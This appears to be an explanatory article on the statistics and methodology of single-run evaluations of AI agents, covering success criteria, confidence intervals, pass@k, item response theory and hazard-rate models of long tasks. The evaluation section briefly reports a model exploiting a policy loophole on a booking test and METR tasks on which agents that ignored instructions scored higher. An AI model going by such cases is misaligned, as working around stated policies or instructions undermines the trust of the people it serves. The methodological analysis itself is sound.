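# Single-run evaluations of AI agents: how success criteria, task difficulty and the definition of failure shape the result

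## What a single-run agent evaluation is and who decides its result

A single-run evaluation of an AI agent is a test in which the agent attempts a long task once, or at most a few times, and people draw conclusions about its abilities from the result. The tasks take hours, days or weeks, and include writing a compiler or a research paper and running a small shop. Researchers turned to such tests partly because the best AI systems now score near the top of many shorter ones. But these tests leave a lot to the evaluator, who has to choose the task, decide when the attempt is over and decide what counts as success. A reader who sees only the headline can rarely tell how much of the result comes from the agent and how much from those choices.

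### Agents, scaffolds, runs and transcripts

A language model, the program at the core of an agent, only produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. Software shows the model the current state of the task, carries out the action the model picks (open a file, run a command, fetch a web page), shows it the result and asks for the next action. A common name for this software, including its tools, standing instructions and memory, is the *scaffold*, and an *agent* is the model and the scaffold together. Usage varies, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and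 colleagues, 2026) reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks what it does and handles the grading.

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task (papers also write "trial", "rollout" or "epoch"). It ends when the agent judges that it has finished, or when it hits a limit on steps, time or money. The *transcript* records everything the model wrote, every tool it used and every result that came back. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

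### Why long tasks usually get one run

The obvious reason to run an evaluation only once is cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for about $40,000, which is less than two dollars a run. Long tasks cost far more. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, survey ten of them, including a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write. It took two weeks and about $20,000, so a hundred repeats would cost two million dollars. Repeating even cheap runs is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that the leaderboard would cost roughly $320,000 if every run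 were done eight times.

Cost cannot be the whole explanation, since one of the ten evaluations in that survey cost under $100. Somebody also has to read the results. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run of a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments models read and write, and the lead agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times. Judging such a run takes a specialist who can connect events hundreds of pages apart, and few people can do that.

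Single runs are common in short tests too. Most papers on agents report a score from one run per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). But a benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages over hundreds of runs, so good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another, which can't happen with a single two-week run.

### From question lists to open-world evaluations

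Kapoor and colleagues arrange AI tests into five levels. The first and simplest is lists of questions with fixed answers, and the second is open-ended chat tests. The third is agent benchmarks that check only the outcome. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent repairs a fault in real software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. The fourth is agent benchmarks that also include an analysis of the transcripts. The fifth is the *open-world evaluation*, which consists of a few long, realistic tasks that people judge mainly by closely reading what the agent did. It differs from a conventional benchmark on five dimensions.

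| Dimension | Typical agent benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Duration and complexity | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks of human effort, over many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
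| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score | Close analysis of transcripts |

No single row determines a test's category. The C compiler project, for example, ran in a sandbox but still counts as open-world because of the rest of its profile. A test can also change category while its tasks stay the same. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert human graders, but people commonly report results from a version that a language model grades automatically.

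### The decisions between a run and its verdict

Suppose a firm asks an agent for a program that merges two customer lists, and wants it by five o'clock. The agent delivers it at six. The program merges the lists correctly, but the code has four copies of the same function and no documentation.

The same files on the disk can count as a success or a failure, depending on how the run is evaluated. The agent passed if the success criterion is correct output, but failed if it is code that another programmer would agree to maintain. If the run has to stop at five, the firm has nothing to grade, but if the agent can keep working, it produces a working program. If the firm's server was also down from two until a quarter past three, an evaluator might treat the outage as an *incidental failure*, one unrelated to the ability being tested, and so subtract the seventy-five minutes and count the work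 as on time. The agent does well compared with last year's agent, which never produced a working program, but badly compared with a competent programmer, who would have finished before lunch. Even a clean success would be weak evidence about unfamiliar work, because the firm chose the task and merging lists is routine.

Much of the trouble comes from the success criterion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises treating a benchmark's own score, a language model's verdict and an automatic check of the transcript as interchangeable measures of success. An agent can, for example, handle a customer's request but break company policy in doing so. Anthropic reports the opposite case, a *false fail*, in which a grader rejects work that does the job. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer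 better than the expected answer. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic addressed grading faults, such as penalising the answer 96.12 when 96.124991 was expected. Anthropic also dealt with faulty tasks and moved to a less restrictive scaffold, so the rise doesn't measure grading error alone. Anthropic recommends *partial credit*, a score for how much of the task the agent did, because a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once.

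Stopping rules also affect the result. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the cap on computation changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. Whether a cap is a flaw depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a budget that halts the agent early spoils a test of its general capacity for cyberattacks. In a test of one particular model, scaffold and budget, the same limit is part of the specification, though the result may not carry over to other settings.

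Deciding which failures to excuse can be even harder. While an agent was publishing an iPhone app for Kapoor and colleagues, a background process in its scaffold crashed and a person had to restart it. Any such human action during a run is called an *intervention*. The researchers attributed the crash to infrastructure and flagged this as a judgment call. If an agent is a model plus its scaffold, the crash was arguably a failure of the agent.

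People judged the C compiler differently because nobody had fixed the comparison in advance. Enthusiasts compared its ability to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with what agents had managed before. Critics compared the compiler with the work of a competent compiler engineer and judged it poor, because it was less efficient than GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations off. Benchmarks also rank models less reliably than they rank complete agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of these rankings at 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents and 0.148 to 0.841 for the models inside them. A headline that credits a model with what one agent did therefore goes well beyond what the run can support.

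### Whether it can, and how often it does

People need different tests to find out whether an agent can ever do a task and how often it does, though they often want one run to show both. An *upper-bound evaluation* measures the best an agent can do under favourable conditions, with a generous budget and people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Measuring average performance, or how often the agent succeeds, takes many runs.

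An agent can be much more likely to succeed at least once in several runs than to succeed in all of them. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs and the runs are independent, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs but, as Anthropic calculates, only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

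One success shows that the agent can do the task, provided that the success criterion was sound and human helpers did not do the hard part. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that succeeds one time in five will sometimes pass a single test. One failure is weaker evidence about both capability and frequency, because the next run might have worked. Which failures to excuse also depends on which of the two the evaluator wants to measure. Solving a CAPTCHA for the agent makes sense if the aim is to find the most it can do, but an evaluator who wants to know how often it will finish unattended should not help.

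### Random error and systematic distortion

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". In the customer-list example, another run might have finished at half past four or not at all. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their agents five times, and in 42% of configurations some runs submitted an answer in time while others did not. Their time limits were five to twenty minutes, so the figure does not apply directly to runs of several days.

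Repeating an evaluation does not remove systematic distortion. If the cut-off is five o'clock, every run that needs until six will fail. The research organisation METR found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score but were graded against a higher one. Anthropic recounts that models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them, and rerunning the test would have produced the same unfair result. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes the contrast in statistical terms. A single sample is unbiased but noisy, and noisiest when the agent succeeds about half the time, whereas the bias of a language model used as a grader remains however many samples it grades.

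The two sorts of error also mix. A strict stopping rule can magnify random variation, because under a tight time limit a few minutes' luck decides whether the agent passes. Repeated runs can share a fault. If several fail because the same test environment is short of memory, they are not independent evidence about the agent. A result is distorted only relative to a claim. Correct output and tidy code are both reasonable standards, but an evaluator who tests for one and reports the other makes an error.

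### The case for running a test once, and the case against

Kapoor and colleagues concede that a test with a sample of one is easy to dismiss as unscientific. They defend such tests partly because one success can give early warning that what an agent does today at great expense and with some help may soon be cheap and common. After their agent got its app into Apple's store almost unaided, they told Apple four weeks before they published, because spammers might do the same in bulk. They also argue that such tests are more realistic than benchmarks. A task precise enough for automatic grading is precise enough for developers to train on, so benchmark scores can overstate useful ability. Scores can also understate it when an agent that could do the work gets stuck on a CAPTCHA.

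Even advocates of the method list many limitations. A run is hard to reproduce exactly, especially if it used the live internet, where the help available to an agent grows over time. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so single runs cannot rank agents cleanly. When humans help, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the agent, and often the only account comes from the people who ran the experiment. Publishing the transcript lets outsiders check the analysis, but it does not show how a second run would have gone.

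These objections matter more for some claims than for others. Without repeated runs, a ranking or a success rate has almost no support. An early warning is much less affected, because it needs only one genuine success. But it depends more on the success criterion than a benchmark average does, because its only evidence could be a *false pass*, work that the evaluator accepts although it does not do the task. The early-warning argument also does not justify concluding from one failed run that agents cannot do the task.

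## What probability theory says about one run or a few

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with the same probability p on every run, and no run affects another. The evaluator wants to know p but sees only successes and failures. This model assumes perfect grading and no server crashes, so a real evaluator who relies on the runs alone will know less about p than the model implies.

### What one result rules out

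The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact confidence interval for p, the agent's probability of passing a single run. The 95% interval excludes a low value of p if an agent with that value would do at least as well as the observed result less than 2.5% of the time. It excludes a high value if the agent would do at least as badly less than 2.5% of the time. One success has probability p, so the interval after one success runs from 2.5% to 100%. After one failure, it runs from 0 to 97.5%. Three successes in three runs have probability p³, which equals 2.5% when p is about 29%, so the interval runs from about 29% to 100%. An agent would need about 35 successes in a row to raise the lower end to 90%.

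The 95% means that if evaluators built such intervals repeatedly, at least 95% of them would contain the true p. The probability that p lies in this particular interval is a different quantity, because it depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

These intervals also apply only to the task that the agent attempted. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model answers each question once, a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions does not reduce that part. A hundred runs of the C compiler project would measure an agent's success rate on that project quite well, but they would provide little evidence about its rate on other large programs.

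### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use a normal approximation. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve, so analysts take the observed success rate r from n runs, compute the standard error √(r(1 − r)/n), and draw an interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of r. After a single run, r is 0 or 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which after one success would imply that the agent never fails.

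The table compares this approximation with the exact interval and two alternatives. The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well in small samples. The Bayesian interval here assumes, before any runs are observed, that every value of p is equally likely.

| Result | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% | 21–100% | 16–99% | 100–100% |
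| 0 of 1 | 0–97.5% | 0–79% | 1–84% | 0–0% |
| 2 of 3 | 9–99% | 21–94% | 19–93% | 13–120% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 44–100% | 40–99% | 100–100% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested methods of computing intervals for a success rate on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also did badly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at all four sizes, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

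*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) later reported similar findings. Bootstrap intervals for pass/fail data contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 simulated data points and about 86% of the time with 15 points from real evaluations. Wilson intervals contained it about 96% of the time in both cases.

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. The disagreement is about samples of dozens or a few hundred, and nobody in this debate defends the approximation for three runs. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a safe minimum because it depends too much on the case.

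### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A succeeds at a task 60% of the time and agent B 40% of the time, and each gets one run. A succeeds and B fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B succeeds and A fails with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. They tie in the remaining 48% of cases. When there is a winner, it is the worse agent 31% of the time. With three runs each, A still comes out ahead only 54% of the time, while B does so 18% of the time and they tie 28% of the time.

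With three runs per agent, no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided Fisher's exact test. The most extreme result is that A succeeds in all three runs and B fails in all three. There are 20 ways to distribute three successes among six runs, all equally likely if the agents are equally good. One gives all three successes to A and another gives all three to B, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

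Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious in small samples. When one agent succeeds in all three of its runs and another fails all three, the test gives a p-value of 1 in 20. This equals the chance that the loser is really better in a Bayesian calculation that starts with an imaginary failure for the winner and an imaginary success for the loser. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, that chance falls to 1 in 70. But this prior treats huge gaps between agents as common, which would be a strange assumption for two versions of the same agent.

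An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Miller's formula, applied to repeated runs of one task, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95 runs per agent.

A common variant of the calculation sets the significance threshold as if both agents succeeded half the time, and gives 97 runs per agent. At the C compiler's price of $20,000 a run, testing two agents would cost almost $4 million.

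Larger gaps need far fewer runs. With five runs per agent, Fisher's test separates an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time in about 74% of comparisons. But the gaps researchers report are usually small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on a 500-task coding benchmark takes about nine passes through the benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins that nine papers reported for methods that automatically improve agents. Detecting the median margin of 3.4 points takes 5 to 23 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark. Detecting the lower-quartile margin of 1.2 points takes 33 to 181.

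### Retries and selective reporting

If runs on a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k runs (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k runs succeed (pass^k) is p^k.

In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator has m runs, of which c succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard estimators, which count the possible sets of k runs. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

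pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten runs. Of the 120 possible sets of three runs, 85 have at least one success, so the estimate for pass@3 is 71%. Only one set has three successes, so the estimate for pass^3 is 0.8%. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k need at least k runs, so a single run can't estimate either measure for any k above one.

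On a benchmark, the evaluator has to apply these formulas to each task and then average the results. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

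Unreported retries mislead readers. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A developer who publishes only that success makes a weak agent look capable. Readers can get the same false impression without anyone intending it if ten teams each try once and only the successful ones write a post.

Announcing only successes weakens the evidence they provide. A success in a single planned run is six times as likely from an agent that succeeds 60% of the time as from one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the developer ran ten attempts and would have announced any success, the announcement is only about 1.5 times as likely from the better agent, because both agents usually succeed at least once. Collecting only failures has the same effect, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in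 ten runs. Disclosing the number of attempts solves the problem. One success in ten is informative and gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the success rate.

Selection can also distort averages. A developer who tries several versions of a system and reports the best score will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck, an effect called the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the winner's score on the data used to select it could make near ties and slight regressions look like gains.

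### How difficulty changes the meaning of a result

So far p has been a single number. It depends on both the agent and the task, and item response theory, which researchers developed for educational tests, separates the two. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

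P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. Suppose a run came from either a stronger agent with ability 2 or a weaker one with ability 0, and we don't know which. The ratio of the two agents' probabilities of producing the run's result measures how strongly that result favours one agent over the other.

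| Task difficulty | Stronger agent succeeds | Weaker agent succeeds | A success favours | A failure favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (−2) | 98.2% | 88.1% | Stronger, 1.1 to 1 | Weaker, 6.6 to 1 |
| Medium (1) | 73.1% | 26.9% | Stronger, 2.7 to 1 | Weaker, 2.7 to 1 |
| Hard (4) | 11.9% | 1.8% | Stronger, 6.6 to 1 | Weaker, 1.1 to 1 |

Success on the easy task does almost nothing to show which agent was run, because both usually succeed. Failure there is informative because the weaker agent fails 11.9% of the time and the stronger one only 1.8%. On the hard task, success is the informative result. Someone who initially considered the two agents equally likely would be 87% sure it was the weaker one after a failure on the easy task, or the stronger one after a success on the hard task.

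But surprising results are rare. The stronger agent fails the hard task 88% of the time, and an evaluator learns very little from that failure. Tasks near the agent's own level work best for measuring ability in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard error of an ability estimate as roughly one divided by the square root of the total information in the tasks. In the Rasch model, a run contributes information p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. One ideally chosen run therefore leaves a standard error of about 2 units, as large as the gap between these agents. Reducing it to half a unit would take 16 such runs.

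### How incidental failures and false passes weaken the evidence

The 6.6-to-1 ratios assume that every failure reflects the agent's ability and that every pass is real. They shrink quickly when this isn't true.

Suppose 10% of all runs on the easy task fail for an incidental reason, such as a server crash, whichever agent is running, and the other 90% go as before. The stronger agent now fails with probability 10% + 90% × 1.8% = 11.6%, and the weaker agent with probability 10% + 90% × 11.9% = 20.7%. The weaker agent is therefore only 1.8 times as likely to fail as the stronger one, down from 6.6 times, so a failure is weaker evidence of which agent was running. Crashes, which are unrelated to ability, now make up about 86% of the stronger agent's failures.

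False passes weaken the evidence in the same way on the hard task. If the grader wrongly accepts 10% of failed runs, the stronger agent passes with probability 11.9% + 10% × 88.1% = 20.7%, and the weaker one with probability 1.8% + 10% × 98.2% = 11.6%. The ratio again falls from 6.6 to 1.8, so someone who began undecided would be only 64% sure that a pass came from the stronger agent.

Crashes don't weaken the evidence from a success on the hard task, because they cut both agents' success rates by a tenth and leave the ratio between them at 6.6. For the same reason, false passes don't weaken the evidence from a failure on the easy task. An evaluator should therefore worry most about the grading after a surprising success and about the infrastructure after a surprising failure.

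Even a low rate of incidental failure reduces the ratio substantially, because genuine failures are rare. On the easy task, the ratio falls from 6.6 to 4.6 if 1% of runs fail incidentally, to 3.6 if 2% do, and to 2.4 if 5% do.

Excusing incidental failures can restore the evidence, but only if the evaluator identifies them correctly. People who already believe in an agent may be quicker to blame its failures on the server, and then its record will seem to confirm their belief. A fixed rule avoids this bias, but it still has to define which failures to excuse. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks that runs each agent once per task, the model provider refused two runs of Gemini 4 Argon before a final submission, and the benchmark counts both as failures. That is reasonable for a customer who needs finished work, but it provides little evidence of whether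 the model could have solved the tasks.

Item response theory has standard parameters for false passes, which raise the floor of a task's success probability, and for incidental failures, which lower its ceiling. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a four-parameter model with a floor above zero, to allow for lucky guesses, and a ceiling below one, to allow for accidental mistakes by able test-takers.

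Estimating these limits from scores alone is difficult. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested eight AI safety benchmarks and found none where the four-parameter model was preferable to simpler ones. The fitting procedure sometimes broke down, with up to about 5,000 parameters to estimate from only about 170 patterns of responses. The benchmarks may still have contained such errors, since the scores couldn't reveal them. The paper also rejected the simple Rasch model on all eight benchmarks, because some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The ratio of 6.6 is therefore only an illustration, but errors swamp rare results whatever the exact ratio.

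### Long tasks as chains of steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR to propose a simple model of this. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next moment. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, measured by how long a human would need. Each agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

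The model assumes that a task consists of many small steps with independent chances of failure, and that failing any step fails the whole task. If an agent completes one hour of work with probability q, it completes n hours with probability q^n. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Under the model, its success rate is 80% on tasks about a third that long and 99% on tasks about one-seventieth that long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, METR estimated task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

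If the constant-hazard model were right, a single success on a long task would be very informative. Suppose an agent completes a task that takes a human 100 hours. The exact interval for its success rate on that task has a lower bound of 2.5%, which under the model implies a half-life of at least 19 hours and a success rate of at least 96% on one-hour tasks. A single failure on the same task would show only that the half-life is below about 2,700 hours.

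Ord no longer thinks the hazard is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, which fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve gives the chance of success as e^−(t/s)^k, where t is the task length, s sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and declines during the task when k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. If k is 0.6, the 100-hour success implies a success rate of at least 79% on one-hour tasks, compared with at least 96% under a constant hazard. The task length at which an agent reaches 99% success also falls, from one-seventieth of its 50% length to less than one-thousandth. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different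 values for them.

The declining hazard may itself result from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have one of four hours, the average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks and 38% on two-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict 30% for two hours, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, even though the hazard is constant within every task. This happens because the easier tasks make up more of the successes at longer lengths. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kind of curve METR fits can, if it is shallow enough, come from tasks whose hazards are constant, falling or even rising.

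Repeated runs help to separate these explanations because they show how much tasks differ. But separating them also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. These were not agent tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for agents, but the results show that a two-day task need not behave like two one-day tasks in a row.

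The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks get longer, concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated, and argues that this makes long tasks exponentially more likely to fail. That last inference is weak, because positive correlation can also raise the chance of success. If 20 steps each fail 5% of the time, the chance of a run with no errors is 36% when errors are independent, but 95% when they are perfectly correlated, so that either all the steps fail or none do. Correlation lowers the chance of success when an early mistake makes later steps more likely to fail, for example because the agent builds on a faulty file. If the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, the independent-step model underestimates its chance of success, since a failed step no longer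 fails the task.

### What partial scores, shared tasks and prior knowledge can recover

Partial credit provides more information from an expensive run, but 20 separately scored parts of a project are not 20 independent tests, because one bad early design decision can ruin many of them. For n parts with an average correlation r between their scores, the equivalent number of independent observations is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Twenty parts are equivalent to about seven independent observations if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Miller found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks that group related questions. On one reading test, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

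A partial score can also measure something different from success. In *FrontierCS 2*, a run passed only if every metric met its target at once, so some runs passed with a final score no better than the human reference, while some with a higher score failed.

Giving both agents the same tasks removes one source of noise, since neither can get an easier set. In an example by Miller where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question cuts the variance of the difference by a third. The luck of individual runs remains, and it can be the larger source of noise. Wiedmann and colleagues attributed 53.9% of the variance in their scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. With only one task, it still takes about 97 runs each to tell apart two agents that succeed 60% and 40% of the time. With several tasks and one run per agent on each,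 only the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. A simple sign test needs at least six such tasks to give a p-value below 0.05, and with six, all must favour the same agent.

Earlier results on similar tasks can also improve the estimate. If an agent has succeeded on 12 of 20 such tasks, and every success rate was considered equally likely before those results, the best estimate of its chance of success on the next task is 59%. One more success raises the estimate to 61%, and a failure lowers it to 57%. Without the earlier results, a single success would have raised it from 50% to 67%. Bowyer and colleagues nevertheless prefer priors that contain little information, because a well-informed prior narrows the error bars only if the information is right, and the choice of prior can be arbitrary.

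One run is a good guide to the next if the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at the task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent. In *AgentLens* (2026), half of 32 test cases gave mixed results over five repeats, but the researchers had chosen the model because it was unreliable.

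Prior beliefs have most influence when an agent does something no agent has done before. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent can do the task at all, and that if it can, it succeeds 60% of the time. The grader wrongly accepts 10% of failed runs. After one pass, the sceptic should put the chance that the agent is capable at 25%, while someone who started at 50% should put it at 86%. A second pass would raise the sceptic's estimate to 68% if the grader's errors on the two runs were independent. With a grader that wrongly accepts only 1% of failed runs, a single pass would raise the sceptic's estimate from 5% to 76%.

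## Experiments that repeat runs, and comparisons between agents

Researchers can measure how much luck affects a run by giving the same agent the same task repeatedly. They have mostly done this with tasks that take minutes or hours and models that are no longer among the best. The comparisons that get the most attention use new models and runs that last for days, but only a few runs per agent.

### Sixty thousand runs on 500 coding tasks

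Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They used three models with public weights: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and tried two randomness settings in each. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

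If the researchers had tested each configuration only once, its score would have depended on which of the ten passes they happened to see. The gap between the best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. DeepSWE on nano-agent, for instance, scored 28.8% in one pass and 32.4% in another. A reported gain of two or three points, based on one pass per agent, may therefore be due to luck.

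Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation between runs. Temperature controls how often a language model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at 0 it always picks the most likely. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at this setting. Runs can differ because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Temperature can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE on nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0, so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 to make a single run more repeatable would also have made the agent perform worse.

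Runs of the same agent diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE on nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference in wording can lead to a different approach. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a piece of code in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for Paginator and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

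Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more because early differences have more time to grow, but their experiment did not test this. Many commercial agents also shorten or summarise the conversation as it goes on. Neither of the scaffolds in the experiment did this, so it is unclear how much variation it adds.

The average over 500 tasks looks fairly stable, but results on individual tasks are much less so. DeepSWE on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 15.5% of tasks in all five runs and 47.1% in none. It solved the remaining tasks, about 37%, in some runs but not others, so the result of a single run on one of those tasks is partly chance.

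The same figures give the chance that a first result will repeat in all of the next four runs. If DeepSWE passes a random task once, the chance that it passes four more times is 15.5/34.4, or 45%. If it fails once, the chance that it fails four more times is 47.1/65.6, or 72%. Its failures repeated more often than its successes largely because it failed most of the time. Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved 63.5% of tasks on average, and its chance of repeating the first result four more times was 77% after a success and 65% after a failure.

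Even the small spread in the benchmark score implies that runs disagree on many individual tasks. DeepSWE's scores on R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If chance affects each task independently, two runs disagree on about 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5% of tasks.

Stronger models should vary less on these tasks. If an agent solves 95% of tasks on average, two of its runs can be expected to disagree on at most 9.5% of them (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). But people who spend two weeks and $20,000 on a task usually choose one near the limit of what agents can do, where mixed results are most likely.

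### Longer tasks and measures of consistency

*Beyond pass@1* tested ten models with public weights on 396 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. The study grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. In the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

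The kind of work mattered as much as task length. On a partial-credit scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks take a person 45 to 60 minutes but an agent only four to eight actions. An agent that succeeds on a task that takes a person an hour may therefore have faced few of the difficulties of a long run.

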